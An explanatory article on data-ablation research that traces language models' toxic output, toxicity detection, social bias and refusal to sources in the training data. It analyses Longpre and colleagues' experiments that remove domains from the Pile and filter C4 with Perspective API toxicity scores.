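# Tracing toxic output, social bias and refusal to parts of the training data by removing them

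## What does it mean to trace a behaviour to part of the training data?

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. To find out which part of that text gave a model a particular behaviour, researchers can remove a part, train a second model on the rest, and compare the two models. This method is called data ablation. Researchers have used it to study several behaviours that affect whether a model is safe to release. These include writing toxic text, which here means text that readers would find rude, insulting, threatening or hateful, and recognising such text, which content moderation depends on. They have also studied social bias, the systematic differences in how a model treats or describes social groups, and refusal, when a model declines to carry out a request.

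### Training stages and corpora

Developers train a modern language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The resulting base model continues whatever text a user gives it by imitating its training text, including any abuse. Post-training then uses much smaller sets of example conversations and ratings of answers to shape the base model into an assistant that follows instructions but refuses some of them. Toxic text enters mostly in pretraining, so most ablations remove it from the pretraining data. The data that leads to refusal may be in either stage.

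Two public collections of pretraining text, or corpora, recur in this research. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, comes from a single 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. It contains English-language news, legal pages, Wikipedia articles and many other kinds of web page. The Pile is an 800-gigabyte collection from 22 named sources. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) groups those sources into nine domains, which are parts of the corpus defined by where the text comes from. Web crawl is the largest at about 27% of the data, followed by code and mathematics (19%), the biomedical archive PubMed (15%), other academic writing (13%) and legal text (9%). Books make up about 7%, as does OpenWeb, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Wikipedia makes up 2% and social media 1%.

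A researcher can remove data from a training corpus by domain or by content. Domain ablation means training a model without one domain, such as a forum, and comparing it with a model trained on the full corpus. A content filter removes documents based on their content, whatever their source. Ablating a forum removes its friendly threads along with its vicious ones. A toxicity filter would remove just the vicious threads from the forum, but it would also remove documents from other domains, such as a novel full of swearing from the books domain.

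The crudest content filters use a word list. The original version of C4, for example, dropped every document that contained a word from a published list of obscenities. Longpre and colleagues mostly used a classifier that gives each document a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and removed every document above a threshold. On C4, a threshold of 0.95 removed 2% of the data and a threshold of 0.3 removed 39%. They also tried an inverse filter, which removes documents from the opposite end of the scale. It removed the 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores, those below 0.06.

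Removing a whole forum and filtering by content support different claims. If a behaviour changes after the forum is removed, the cause might be its abusive text, but it might equally be its topics, slang or habit of short replies, since these were all removed together. A content filter comes closer to isolating the abuse, provided the classifier correctly identifies what is abusive. Even then, the filter can change other properties of the data, because toxic documents differ from harmless ones in other ways. For instance, Longpre and colleagues found that high-toxicity documents in both C4 and the Pile were much longer than average.

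### Influence as a difference between two models

Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, put the comparison into a formula. Let $Z$ be one dataset within the training data and $Z'$ a set of test texts, divided into batches $z'_1, z'_2, \ldots$ Write $\theta_0$ for the model trained on everything and $\theta_{-Z}$ for the model trained without $Z$. The influence of $Z$ on $Z'$ is then

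$$I(Z', Z) = \sum_j \left[ L(z'_j, \theta_{-Z}) - L(z'_j, \theta_0) \right]$$

where $L$ is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a text. A low loss means that the model gave the text a high probability. So the influence is positive when the model predicts the test texts worse for not having seen $Z$.

Suppose the test texts are toxic sentences, and the loss per token is 3.0 for the full model and 3.2 for the model without $Z$. The influence is +0.2 per token. Since $e^{-0.2}$ is about 0.82, removing $Z$ makes each token of the toxic sentences about 18% less probable on average, so $Z$ had been making such sentences more likely.

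Nothing in this construction depends on loss. Any number that describes a model's behaviour can take its place. If $B(\theta)$ is the share of prompts to which model $\theta$ responds with toxic text, the effect of removing $Z$ is

$$\Delta_B(Z) = B(\theta_{-Z}) - B(\theta_0)$$

A source that increases toxic output has a positive influence on the loss for toxic test sentences (the model trained without it predicts them less well) but a negative $\Delta_B$ (the model trained without it writes fewer of them). The two quantities can also lead to different conclusions about a source, because loss on a fixed test set measures how probable those particular sentences are, nearly all of which the model would never produce unprompted, while a behavioural score measures what the model writes when sampled.

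Both versions describe the difference that $Z$ makes given the rest of the corpus. A source full of abuse can have an influence near zero if the model can learn the same thing from the remaining text. Both versions also need a complete training run for every source tested, so such studies are few and use small models. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters and described their study as the largest published of its kind.

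### Four ways to train without a dataset

"Trained without $Z$" can describe several different procedures, because removing $Z$ leaves less text and the researcher has to decide what to do about the shortfall.

Suppose a corpus has 100 billion tokens, 10 billion of them from a forum with a bad reputation. A model trained on all of it gives toxic continuations to 30% of test prompts. The table shows what four experimental designs might find. All the numbers are invented.

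| Design | Training text, in billions of tokens | Toxic generation | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus, for comparison | 90 other + 10 forum | 30% | |
| Less data | 90 other | 24% | What if the developer had left the forum out and trained on what remained? |
| Fixed training budget | 100 other | 26% | For the same amount of training, what changes if other text takes the forum's place? |
| Constant clean text | 90 other + 0, 10 or 20 forum | 24%, 30%, 34% | What does each further helping of forum text do when no other text has to make way for it? |
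| Random removal | 81 other + 9 forum | 28% | How much would the loss of any 10 billion tokens have changed? |

Removing the forum and training on the remaining data reduces toxic generation the most, by six points. But that model also had a tenth less training, which may itself change how it writes. Removing 10 billion tokens at random, so that the forum keeps its 10% share, tests this. Toxic generation then falls by two points, which leaves four points attributable to the forum itself.

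Fixing the training budget gives the same four points directly, because both models process 100 billion tokens. (The results agree because the example assumes that the effects of quantity and kind add together, which may not be true of real training.) But other text has to replace the forum text, and the result depends on the replacement. A fall of four points means that forum text raises toxic output more than its replacement does. If the researcher had used encyclopaedia articles instead of more of the same mixture, the fall might have been larger, even though the forum text was the same.

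A fixed token budget also makes it hard to study the effect of dose. Every extra token of forum text replaces a token of something else, so a trend could come from the growing forum share or from the shrinking remainder. Holding the other text at 90 billion tokens and adding forum text on top removes that ambiguity, but the models then train on different amounts of text, up to 110 billion tokens for the largest dose. With a single dose of 10 billion tokens, this design compares the same two models as removing the forum text and training on the rest. With several doses, it also shows how behaviour changes with the amount of forum text, including amounts larger than in the original corpus.

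Isonuma and Titov argue for the fixed budget. Under an earlier definition, which they take from Koh and colleagues (2019), the second model trains on whatever data remains, and they object that this exaggerates the influence of large datasets. In one version of their own training mixture, 96,000 of the 320,000 sequences came from web crawl and 16,000 from Wikipedia, so leaving out web crawl shrinks the training data by 30%, while leaving out Wikipedia shrinks it by 5%. Web crawl will then look more influential even if a page of it affects the model no more than a page of Wikipedia. Training every model for the same number of steps removes this advantage.

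Keeping the number of training steps fixed has a small drawback, because the steps that would have used the removed data need other text. In another version of the experiment, each of eight datasets supplied 40,000 sequences. With one dataset removed, the remaining 280,000 sequences have to fill 320,000 places, so the model sees some text twice. A laboratory with spare data can use new text instead, which avoids the repetition but introduces material that the model trained on all eight datasets never saw.

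Published papers do not always make their design clear. Longpre and colleagues say that their filters reduce the amount of training data, and they warn that this may explain some of the losses in performance. But they list a single training length, 88,064 steps, for all models of a given size. The filtered models therefore had less distinct text but the same amount of training, so the comparison is closer to one with a fixed training budget than to one with less training data.

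### Scoring toxicity with the Perspective API

Researchers cannot read a whole corpus to filter it or a million continuations to grade them, so in most of this literature they use the Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has run since 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers filtered training data with it in 29 of these papers and evaluated language models with it in 61.

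A user sends Perspective API a short text and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for each of several attributes. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines the main attribute, toxicity, as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is "likely to make someone leave ...". It also lists insult, profanity, identity attack, threat, severe toxicity and sexually explicit content. The service receives only the text, without information about the speaker or the surrounding conversation. The scores come from a neural network trained on human judgements of online comments. In 2020, those comments came from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, according to *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020).

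Gehman and colleagues read the score as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw calibrates the network's raw output. Hartmann and colleagues object that the calibration assumes half of all texts are toxic, which no real corpus resembles. If the score is a correct probability for a half-and-half collection, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9:1 that the text is toxic. If only 4% of texts are toxic, roughly the upper limit in published estimates for online content, the prior odds drop from 1:1 to 1:24. The odds for this text then become 9:24, a probability of 27%. At a score of 0.5, the usual cut-off, the probability is 4%.

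This is less of a problem for an ablation, which needs only the difference between two models. If the same version of the classifier scores both models' outputs against the same cut-off, the difference is meaningful even where the absolute level is not. The version must be the same because Jigsaw has retrained the classifier over the years without announcing every change. Nobody will be able to rerun the scoring after December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service.

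Some studies, such as the one by Longpre and colleagues, use Perspective both to decide which documents to remove and to grade the model trained on the rest. If Perspective misclassifies text in a particular dialect, for example, the error affects both the filter and the grade, so the experiment cannot expose it.

### Measuring toxic generation

Toxic generation is how often a model's continuations of a set of prompts receive a high toxicity score. The standard prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset by Gehman and colleagues. They took sentences from the same kind of Reddit-linked web pages that make up OpenWeb and scored them with Perspective. Because toxic sentences are rare, they drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, 100,000 in all. They then split each sentence in half and used the first half as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic, with a score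 of at least 0.5, and about 77,000 are not.

The model under test then writes 25 continuations of each prompt, up to 20 tokens long in the original study, and Perspective scores them. Gehman and colleagues report expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest score among the 25, averaged over prompts. They also report toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 reaches 0.5.

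Toxicity probability is easy to misread because it can be much higher than the chance that a single continuation is toxic. If each continuation has an independent 3% chance of being toxic, the chance that at least one of 25 is toxic is $1 - 0.97^{25}$, or 53%. A model with a toxicity probability near one half may therefore write toxic text only once in every thirty or forty attempts. A modest change in that underlying rate can also change the published figure a lot.

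Longpre and colleagues keep the 25 continuations and the cut-off of 0.5, but report toxic and non-toxic prompts separately. They also add a second set of prompts that mention gender, race or religion. For that set, they sample 50 continuations per prompt and average the share that is toxic, which is much closer to measuring how often a single continuation is toxic. The test can be run on base models because it requires no training beyond pretraining.

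### Measuring toxicity detection

Detection is different in this respect. Longpre and colleagues first fine-tune each pretrained model (train it further on labelled examples) and then test it on examples it has not seen. All models get the same fine-tuning, so any systematic gap between them must come from pretraining. The test measures how much pretraining helps a model that is then fine-tuned for the task, not whether the base model could pick out an insult when asked.

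Three datasets supply the examples, and each has its own idea of what to detect.

- ToxiGen, by Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, has 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, which the language model GPT-3 wrote to order. Half are toxic and half benign, and 98.2% contain no slur or swear word, so a list of bad words is almost useless here.
- Social Bias Frames, by Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Social Bias Frames*, has 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites. The detection task uses the annotators' answers on whether a post could offend anyone. Pairs of annotators agreed on this 76% of the time, so the labels are themselves somewhat soft.
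- DynaHate, by Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, has about 40,000 entries, 54% of them hateful. Trained annotators wrote them over four rounds with the aim of fooling a classifier, which then learned from its failures before the next round. Longpre and colleagues test on rounds three and four.

The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC-ROC, which is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a model rates three toxic texts 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.5 and 0.1, there are six pairs of a toxic and a harmless text. Only the pair of 0.4 and 0.5 is in the wrong order, so the score is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUC-ROC needs no cut-off, whereas researchers measuring toxic generation have to choose an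 arbitrary one.

Isonuma and Titov also use ToxiGen, but for a different purpose. They compute the loss on its toxic statements. This measures how readily a model would produce such sentences, not how well it distinguishes them from benign ones.

### Measuring social bias and refusal

Most tests of social bias take one of two forms. One is the paired-sentence test, which compares the probabilities a model gives to two sentences that differ only in the group they name, where one matches a stereotype and the other does not. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence gets the higher probability. Over many pairs, a model that favours neither kind of sentence would score about 50%.

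Pronoun tests such as WinoBias look for stereotypes about who does which job. In "The mechanic called the nurse because she had the keys", "she" could refer to either person, and a model that leans towards the nurse may be relying on a stereotype. The test therefore uses sentences whose wording makes clear who the pronoun refers to, half with the stereotype and half against it, and compares accuracy on the two halves. Isonuma and Titov again measure the model's loss on the sentences instead of its accuracy. Neither test involves offensive language, so a model can become less toxic without becoming less biased.

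Researchers measure refusal with two rates, the share of harmful requests that a model declines and the share of harmless requests that it declines. A high rate on the harmless requests is called over-refusal. The harmless list often includes requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Either rate alone can mislead, since a model that declined everything would have a perfect score on the harmful list. To decide whether an answer counts as a refusal, researchers search it for stock phrases of apology or have a second model classify it. The phrase search misses answers that change the subject. A base model may well change the subject, or write more requests of the same kind, because it has not yet been trained to answer requests.

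## Which sources make a model write toxic text?

Books and web pages raised toxic output most in the reference experiment on this question, which Longpre and colleagues released in 2023 and formally published in 2024. They trained one model on the full Pile and nine more on copies that each lacked one domain, then measured how often each model wrote toxic text and how well it recognised such text. The models are small by the standards of 2026 and had no post-training as assistants. The results therefore show what a base model picks up from its sources, which may differ from how a finished product behaves.

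### The nine domains

Longpre and colleagues grouped the Pile's 22 sources into domains by theme, and some of the domain names can be misleading. Social consists of the technology forum Hacker News, European Parliament proceedings, emails from the energy company Enron, subtitles from films and YouTube videos, and chat logs from a channel about the Ubuntu operating system. It contains no Reddit threads or Twitter posts. Books combines a general collection of literature, classics from before 1919 and a set of unpublished works. Common Crawl is a filtered selection of ordinary pages from a web crawl.

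The compilers of the Pile had already left out some candidate sources for being too toxic or explicit, so the experiment gives no estimate of how training on such sources would affect a model's toxicity.

The domains also overlap. Longpre and colleagues call their grouping subjective and point out that Wikipedia, books and web crawl all contain some academic material. A model trained without one domain may therefore still learn much of the same content from the others.

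Each model trained on about 185 billion tokens, in batches of 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens. When one domain was missing, the others filled its share. Without Common Crawl, for example, Books and OpenWeb each grew from 6.9% of the training data to 9.4%.

To measure generation, the researchers used the pretrained models without fine-tuning and sampled each token from the model's 40 most probable. To measure detection, they fine-tuned each model separately on ToxiGen, Social Bias Frames and DynaHate, for 10,000 steps each.

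### What changed when each domain was missing

The table shows the average change for each behaviour, as a percentage of the full model's results. A negative number means less toxic writing in the generation column and worse recognition in the detection column.

| Missing domain | Share of the Pile | Toxic generation | Toxicity detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2 | −1.3 |
| OpenWeb | 6.9% | −5.2 | −1.5 |
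| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Academic | 12.9% | −1.2 | 0.0 |
| PubMed | 14.9% | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Social | 1.2% | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Legal | 9.0% | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2 | −0.4 |

Removing Books, OpenWeb or Common Crawl made the model write less toxic text but also made it worse at recognising toxic text after fine-tuning. No other removal lowered detection by more than 0.4%. Of the three, Books had the largest effect on generation and Common Crawl had the largest effect on detection.

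Domain size does not explain these results. Code and mathematics made up 19% of the Pile, but removing them changed toxic generation by less than 1%. Books and OpenWeb were each about a third of that size. For each percentage point of the corpus removed, toxic generation fell by about 0.9% for Books and 0.75% for OpenWeb, but by 0.08% for Common Crawl.

The losses in detection were small, partly because fine-tuning teaches every model the task. Without Common Crawl, the score on the third round of DynaHate fell from 88.7 to 85.3 (on a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking), while the other three test scores fell by less than two points each. Longpre and colleagues also tested the models on 27 sets of questions unrelated to toxicity, and removing the same three domains again hurt performance most. The average fell by 4.8% without Common Crawl, 2.7% without Books and 1.4% without OpenWeb. Some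 of the loss in detection may therefore reflect a more general loss of ability.

### Where the toxic text was

The simplest explanation for the generation results is that a model reproduces the kind of text it was trained on, so the most toxic sources should contribute most to toxic output. Longpre and colleagues ran Perspective API on the corpus to find the toxic text. Books had the most toxic documents of any domain, with far more profanity and sexual content than the rest of the Pile. Books and the web domains had the highest concentrations of text that the classifier rated as toxic, and removing them reduced toxic generation most. Wikipedia, whose removal increased toxic generation, had about half the average level of profanity.

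The agreement is good, but the same classifier, Perspective API, scored both the corpus and the models' output. Perspective API learned from online comments. If it overrates the toxicity of frank language in fiction, it would score books too high, along with the continuations of a model that learned to write in that style from books. The two measurements would then agree even if few readers objected to either text.

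Books also ranked near the top for quality, second only to Wikipedia. Text can score high on both toxicity and quality because the two scores measure different things. The quality score came from a simple classifier that Google had used to select data for its language models PaLM and GLaM. It uses the words in a document, ignoring their order, to estimate how closely the document resembles Wikipedia and books rather than other text. Books therefore score well partly because they are one of the classifier's standards for quality. The toxicity score depends on features such as swearing, insults and sexual language, which many well-edited novels contain. Longpre and colleagues attribute books' high scores on both measures to strong language and erotic subjects.

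Across the corpora as a whole, documents with high toxicity scores were of higher quality, on average, than documents with low ones. High-toxicity documents in the Pile were also 3.5 times as long as average, and Longpre and colleagues think the books may explain this. A developer who selects text that resembles Wikipedia and books can therefore end up with more toxic training data, and Longpre and colleagues found that quality filtering made models generate more toxic text.

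Wikipedia and Books had opposite effects on toxic generation, even though this classifier rated them the two highest-quality domains. Its quality ratings are therefore a poor guide to how a source will affect a model's language.

The ablation also does not show that the toxic passages in books caused the effect, because removing the domain removed nearly all of the Pile's long fiction, with its dialogue, quarrels and first-person narrators. A model trained without this material may be less likely to continue a sentence as a scene from a story, and such scenes may contain more swearing than other continuations. A researcher could separate these explanations by comparing a model trained without the books that have high toxicity scores to one trained without the same quantity of milder books.

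### How the generation score combines three tests

The single figure for toxic generation combines three tests with different units. Two of them, on toxic and harmless prompts, report the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. The third, on prompts that mention gender, race or religion, reports the average percentage of continuations that were toxic.

| Missing domain | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts | Prompts that mention a group |
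|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 45.4 | 4.6 |
| Books | 87.4 | 43.5 | 4.0 |
| OpenWeb | 88.0 | 42.1 | 4.3 |
| Common Crawl | 87.8 | 46.2 | 4.3 |
| Academic | 86.5 | 46.4 | 4.5 |
| PubMed | 87.6 | 46.3 | 4.6 |
| Social | 85.4 | 47.2 | 4.7 |
| Code and mathematics | 87.6 | 46.5 | 4.7 |
| Legal | 88.2 | 46.1 | 4.7 |
| Wikipedia | 89.0 | 49.4 | 4.8 |

Longpre and colleagues describe their summary figures as mean performance relative to a baseline. Their published numbers fit a plain average of the three relative changes. For Books, the calculation is

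$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{87.4-88.9}{88.9}+\frac{43.5-45.4}{45.4}+\frac{4.0-4.6}{4.6}\right)=\frac{-1.7\%-4.2\%-13.0\%}{3}=-6.3\%$$

The published figure is −6.2, and the difference is small enough to come from rounding in the inputs. The result of the same calculation is within half a point of the published score for all nine domains.

More than two thirds of the fall for Books comes from the prompts that mention a group. The full model wrote toxic text in only 4.6% of its continuations of these prompts, so a drop of 0.6 percentage points is a relative change of 13%. The measurement is also imprecise, and the full model's 95% confidence interval (3.9% to 5.3%) includes the 4.0% for the model without Books.

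The domain whose removal most reduced toxic output differed by test: Books for prompts that mention a group, OpenWeb for harmless prompts, and Social, the smallest domain in the Pile, for toxic prompts. Removing Social still gave a composite score of +0.4, because the resulting model wrote toxic continuations of more of the harmless prompts. Film subtitles might teach a model to answer abuse with abuse, which would fit the fall on toxic prompts, but nobody has tested this.

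The OpenWeb result is also harder to interpret because the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts come from the same kind of Reddit-linked page. OpenWeb may contain some of the sentences that Gehman and colleagues cut into prompts, and a model trained on it could complete those from memory. Even without memorisation, the model would predict the style of those pages better than one that had never been trained on them. OpenWeb may therefore have a larger effect on this benchmark than it would on prompts from elsewhere. The prompts that mention a group come from templates instead, and on those, removing OpenWeb lowered the rate only from 4.6% to 4.3%.

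### Does web crawl increase toxic output?

For Common Crawl, the composite is negative, but the three tests behind it gave mixed results. Without this domain, the share of harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation rose from 45.4% to 46.2% (a relative change of +1.8%), while the share of toxic prompts with one fell from 88.9% to 87.8% (−1.2%). Together, these two changes point to a tiny increase in toxic output. The composite is negative only because the rate on prompts that mention a group fell from 4.6% to 4.3% (−6.5%). The three relative changes average −2.0%, against a published figure of −2.1.

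On this evidence, a developer who cared mainly about harmless prompts would therefore have no reason to remove Common Crawl, which is surprising given how much toxic text it contains. One possible explanation is that the text that took its place was at least as toxic. Without Common Crawl, Books and OpenWeb together grew from about 14% of the training data to about 19%, and these are the two domains whose own removal most reduced toxic generation.

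The same mechanism may explain why removing Legal, PubMed, Academic, or Code and mathematics raised the figure for harmless prompts by 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points. These domains contain little everyday conversation or abuse, and without them the model trains on more of everything else. But each figure comes from a single trained model, and an unusually low result for the full model would produce the same pattern.

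How the composite treats toxic prompts also affects the standing of Common Crawl. For every model, nearly nine in ten of these prompts drew at least one toxic continuation, so this percentage can change little even when the chance that a single continuation is toxic changes more. That chance can be roughly estimated by assuming that every prompt in a set is equally risky and that the 25 continuations are independent. For toxic prompts, it is then 8.4% for the full model and 7.4% for the model without Social, a fall of 12%, which is three times the relative change in the published measure.

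If these implied rates replace the published percentages in the average, Books still comes first, at about −8%, and OpenWeb second, at about −6.5%. Common Crawl and Academic are nearly equal, at −2.7% and −2.6%. Real prompts differ in risk, so the exact numbers mean little, but the evidence that Books and OpenWeb contribute to toxic output depends less on the choice of scale than the evidence for Common Crawl does.

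### Why might removing Wikipedia increase toxic output?

Removing Wikipedia, which made up only 2.1% of the data, raised the composite by 4.2%. About two thirds of the increase came from harmless prompts, where the share with at least one toxic continuation rose from 45.4% to 49.4%, the largest change in either direction on that test. By the same rough calculation as before, the chance that any one continuation is toxic rose from 2.4% to 2.7%. Nearly all of the rest came from prompts that mention a group, where the rate rose by 0.2 percentage points, well within its margin of error. The result for toxic prompts barely changed.

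Longpre and colleagues report the increase without explaining it, so what follows is conjecture. Replacing clean text with more toxic text cannot explain much of the increase. When the other domains fill a gap of 2.1%, Books grows from 6.9% of the data to 7.0%, and OpenWeb grows by the same amount. Removing Code and mathematics raised both domains to 8.5% of the data, but the result for harmless prompts rose by only 1.1 percentage points.

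A more promising idea is that Wikipedia has an influence out of proportion to its size because it gives the model a neutral way to write about almost anything. It describes wars, crimes, religions and politicians in a level tone, while many other web pages on these subjects are argumentative. A model that has learned this tone can use it to continue a harmless sentence about a contentious subject. Without Wikipedia, the model may rely more on the argumentative pages. This would also explain why the result for toxic prompts hardly changed, since a neutral continuation rarely fits a prompt that is already abusive.

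*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) offers some indirect support. It compares ordinary pretraining with a method that puts information about a document's source, such as its web address, before the text. The researchers sampled 4,096 passages of 10 to 128 tokens, first with no prompt and then with the address of the English Wikipedia as the prompt. They scored the passages with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier trained on nearly two million labelled comments. Prompting with the address reduced average toxicity for both kinds of model, and more for the one trained with source information.

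Language models can thus associate Wikipedia with less toxic writing, and a web address in the prompt is enough to produce it. The conjecture also requires that the tone carry over to prompts that don't mention Wikipedia. The experiment changed only the prompt, not the training data, so it cannot show how a model would write if it had never been trained on Wikipedia.

Chance is the main alternative explanation for the increase in toxic output, because only one model was trained without Wikipedia. A researcher could test this by training several models with Wikipedia and several without it, each from a different random starting point. If the increase persisted, the researcher could train more models with another neutral reference work in place of Wikipedia. If the loss of Wikipedia's neutral tone caused the increase, toxic output should then return to its original level.

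### Have later experiments confirmed the ranking?

A brief search, focused on 2025 and 2026 and on larger models, found no newer experiments that remove whole sources from pretraining data and measure toxic output. This is weak evidence that none exists. The ranking of Books, OpenWeb and Common Crawl therefore rests on one set of models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on one English corpus. Whether the order would be the same for a model a hundred times larger is unknown. A larger model might need less text to learn a style, so removing one source would change less. It might also separate the styles of its sources more clearly, so that its output depended more on the prompt than on the mix of training data.

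The closest recent experiment adds a source instead of removing one. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) starts with OLMo 1B, an open one-billion-parameter model trained on very little toxic text, and continues its pretraining on a mixture that includes Reddit documents. The study is mainly about a training method that lets a model learn from toxic text without learning to write it, but its comparison models are also relevant to attributing toxicity to a source.

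One comparison model is the original OLMo, which was not trained on the Reddit text. Another is trained in the ordinary way on the whole mixture, including the toxic sentences. For a third, Reddit sentences that a classifier labelled non-toxic replace some of the text from Dolma, OLMo's training corpus. If this third model writes more toxic text than the original, something else about Reddit, such as its topics or informal style, must be contributing, unless the classifier missed some toxic sentences. If the model trained on the whole mixture writes even more toxic text than the third, that suggests the toxic sentences themselves contribute.

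Longpre and colleagues had no control like the one for Reddit. Removing Books also removed the rest of the fiction along with the offensive passages, and removing OpenWeb removed ordinary news and discussion along with the insults. Adding the control would require training another model for each domain, with only that domain's toxic documents removed. The Reddit design also has a limitation, because it adds the new text only after the model has done most of its learning. Text added late in training may have a larger or smaller effect on the model's writing than the same text spread throughout pretraining.

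## How far does toxic output fall as more toxic text is filtered out?

Longpre and colleagues tested toxicity filters of increasing strictness, which allow finer comparisons than keeping or removing a whole source. They trained five models on C4 and five on the Pile, varying the toxicity score above which they removed documents. For each corpus, they also trained a model without any document that contained a word from C4's original list of obscenities. The strictest filter on C4 cut toxic generation by about half, but it also removed 39% of the corpus.

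### Five thresholds and a word list

The table gives the share of each corpus that the filter removed and the change in each behaviour relative to a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. All figures are percentages. Generation and detection are the same composite scores as in the source-removal experiment. Question answering is an average over tests unrelated to toxicity and is given only for C4.

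| Filter | C4: removed | C4: generation | C4: detection | C4: question answering | Pile: removed | Pile: generation | Pile: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 2.3 | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 | 0.9 | −1.9 | −0.5 |
| Score above 0.9 | 5.1 | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 | 2.6 | −9.2 | −0.9 |
| Score above 0.7 | 14.2 | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 | 9.2 | −18.1 | −1.0 |
| Score above 0.5 | 24.2 | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 | 19.3 | −26.7 | −1.6 |
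| Score above 0.3 | 39.2 | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 | 39.9 | −31.1 | −2.7 |
| Word list | 21.4 | −25.6 | −1.8 | – | 29.3 | −28.0 | −1.6 |

On C4, removing the most toxic 2.3% of the data did not change toxic generation, but removing the next 2.8% lowered it by nine points. Each further percentage point of C4 removed lowered it by another 1.1 to 1.6 points, with no sign of levelling off. On the Pile, the decline did level off. Lowering the filter threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 removed another fifth of the corpus but reduced toxic generation by only 4.4 points. Some of that may be noise, since each figure comes from a single trained model and the Pile results for toxic prompts do not fall steadily. The share of toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation was 80.4% at a threshold of 0.9 but 83.3% at the stricter thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5.

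The strictest filter on C4 seems to have cut toxic writing by more than half on every kind of prompt, so the composite probably understates its effect. The share of toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 84.6% to 55.0%, and the share of harmless prompts from 41.8% to 19.8%. By the same rough calculation as before, the chance that a single continuation is toxic fell by 56% on toxic prompts (from 7.2% to 3.1%), by 59% on harmless prompts (from 2.1% to 0.9%) and by 69% on prompts that mention a group (from 3.9% to 1.2%).

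The inverse filter, which removed the 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores, raised toxic generation by 15.6%. With a fixed training budget, this removal increases the share of every other kind of text by only about a twelfth, so toxic output rose by more than the share of toxic documents did. Very clean text may reduce toxic output more than its volume would suggest, as Wikipedia seemed to in the Pile.

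### What the filters cost

Filtering did little harm to toxicity detection until the strictest threshold. On C4, detection scores fell by less than 2% at thresholds down to 0.5, but by 5.2% at 0.3. Nearly all of the additional drop came from DynaHate, a dataset that people wrote to fool a classifier. Scores on its fourth round fell from 84.2 with no filter to 75.6 with the strictest, while scores on ToxiGen fell by less than a point.

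Question answering declined more evenly, by 2.7% at the strictest threshold. Scores fell by 4.4% on tests drawn from web text and 3.8% on tests drawn from Wikipedia, but barely changed on academic questions. The loss of training data probably doesn't fully explain the decline, because Longpre and colleagues also removed 54% of C4 with a quality filter, and question answering improved by 0.7%. It matters more which documents are removed, and the C4 documents with high toxicity scores were also of above-average quality.

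Part of the downside of filtering may come from removing text about harm along with harmful text. A word list drops a court judgment that quotes a slur along with the forum post that used it. A toxicity classifier can avoid some of these mistakes because it considers more than single words, but Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective API labels some neutral text as toxic. The word list seems less precise on C4, where it removed 1.5 times as much text as the classifier did at a threshold of 0.7 but reduced toxic generation by nearly the same amount. On the Pile, the word list reduced toxic generation roughly as much as the classifier would when removing the same amount of text.

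### Filtering by content and dropping a source

Filtering out the 19% of the Pile with toxicity scores above 0.5 cut toxic generation by 26.7%. Dropping Common Crawl, which makes up 27% of the Pile, cut it by 2.1%. Even filtering at 0.9, which removed only 2.6% of the corpus, reduced toxic generation more than removing any single source, including Books.

Longpre and colleagues report two slightly different results for the model trained on the full Pile. It gave toxic continuations to 44.4% of harmless prompts in the filter series and 45.4% in the source series, although every other score is identical. With the lower figure as the baseline, the effect of dropping Common Crawl shrinks to about −1.2%, so the comparison does not depend on which figure is right.

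Perspective API both filtered the training text and scored the output, which gave that filter an advantage, but the word list did nearly as well without it. The list removed 29% of the Pile, about as much as Common Crawl contributes, and toxic generation fell by 28.0%. Using the same classifier for both steps therefore can't explain most of the gap, although Perspective is sensitive to the swear words on the list.

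The better explanation is that toxic text is spread across many sources. Suppose a fifth of every source were toxic. Removing one source and replacing it with text from the others would leave the corpus as toxic as before, so ablating any single source would show no effect. A content filter could still remove all the toxic text. Under a fixed training budget, dropping a source measures only how much that source differs from the rest of the corpus.

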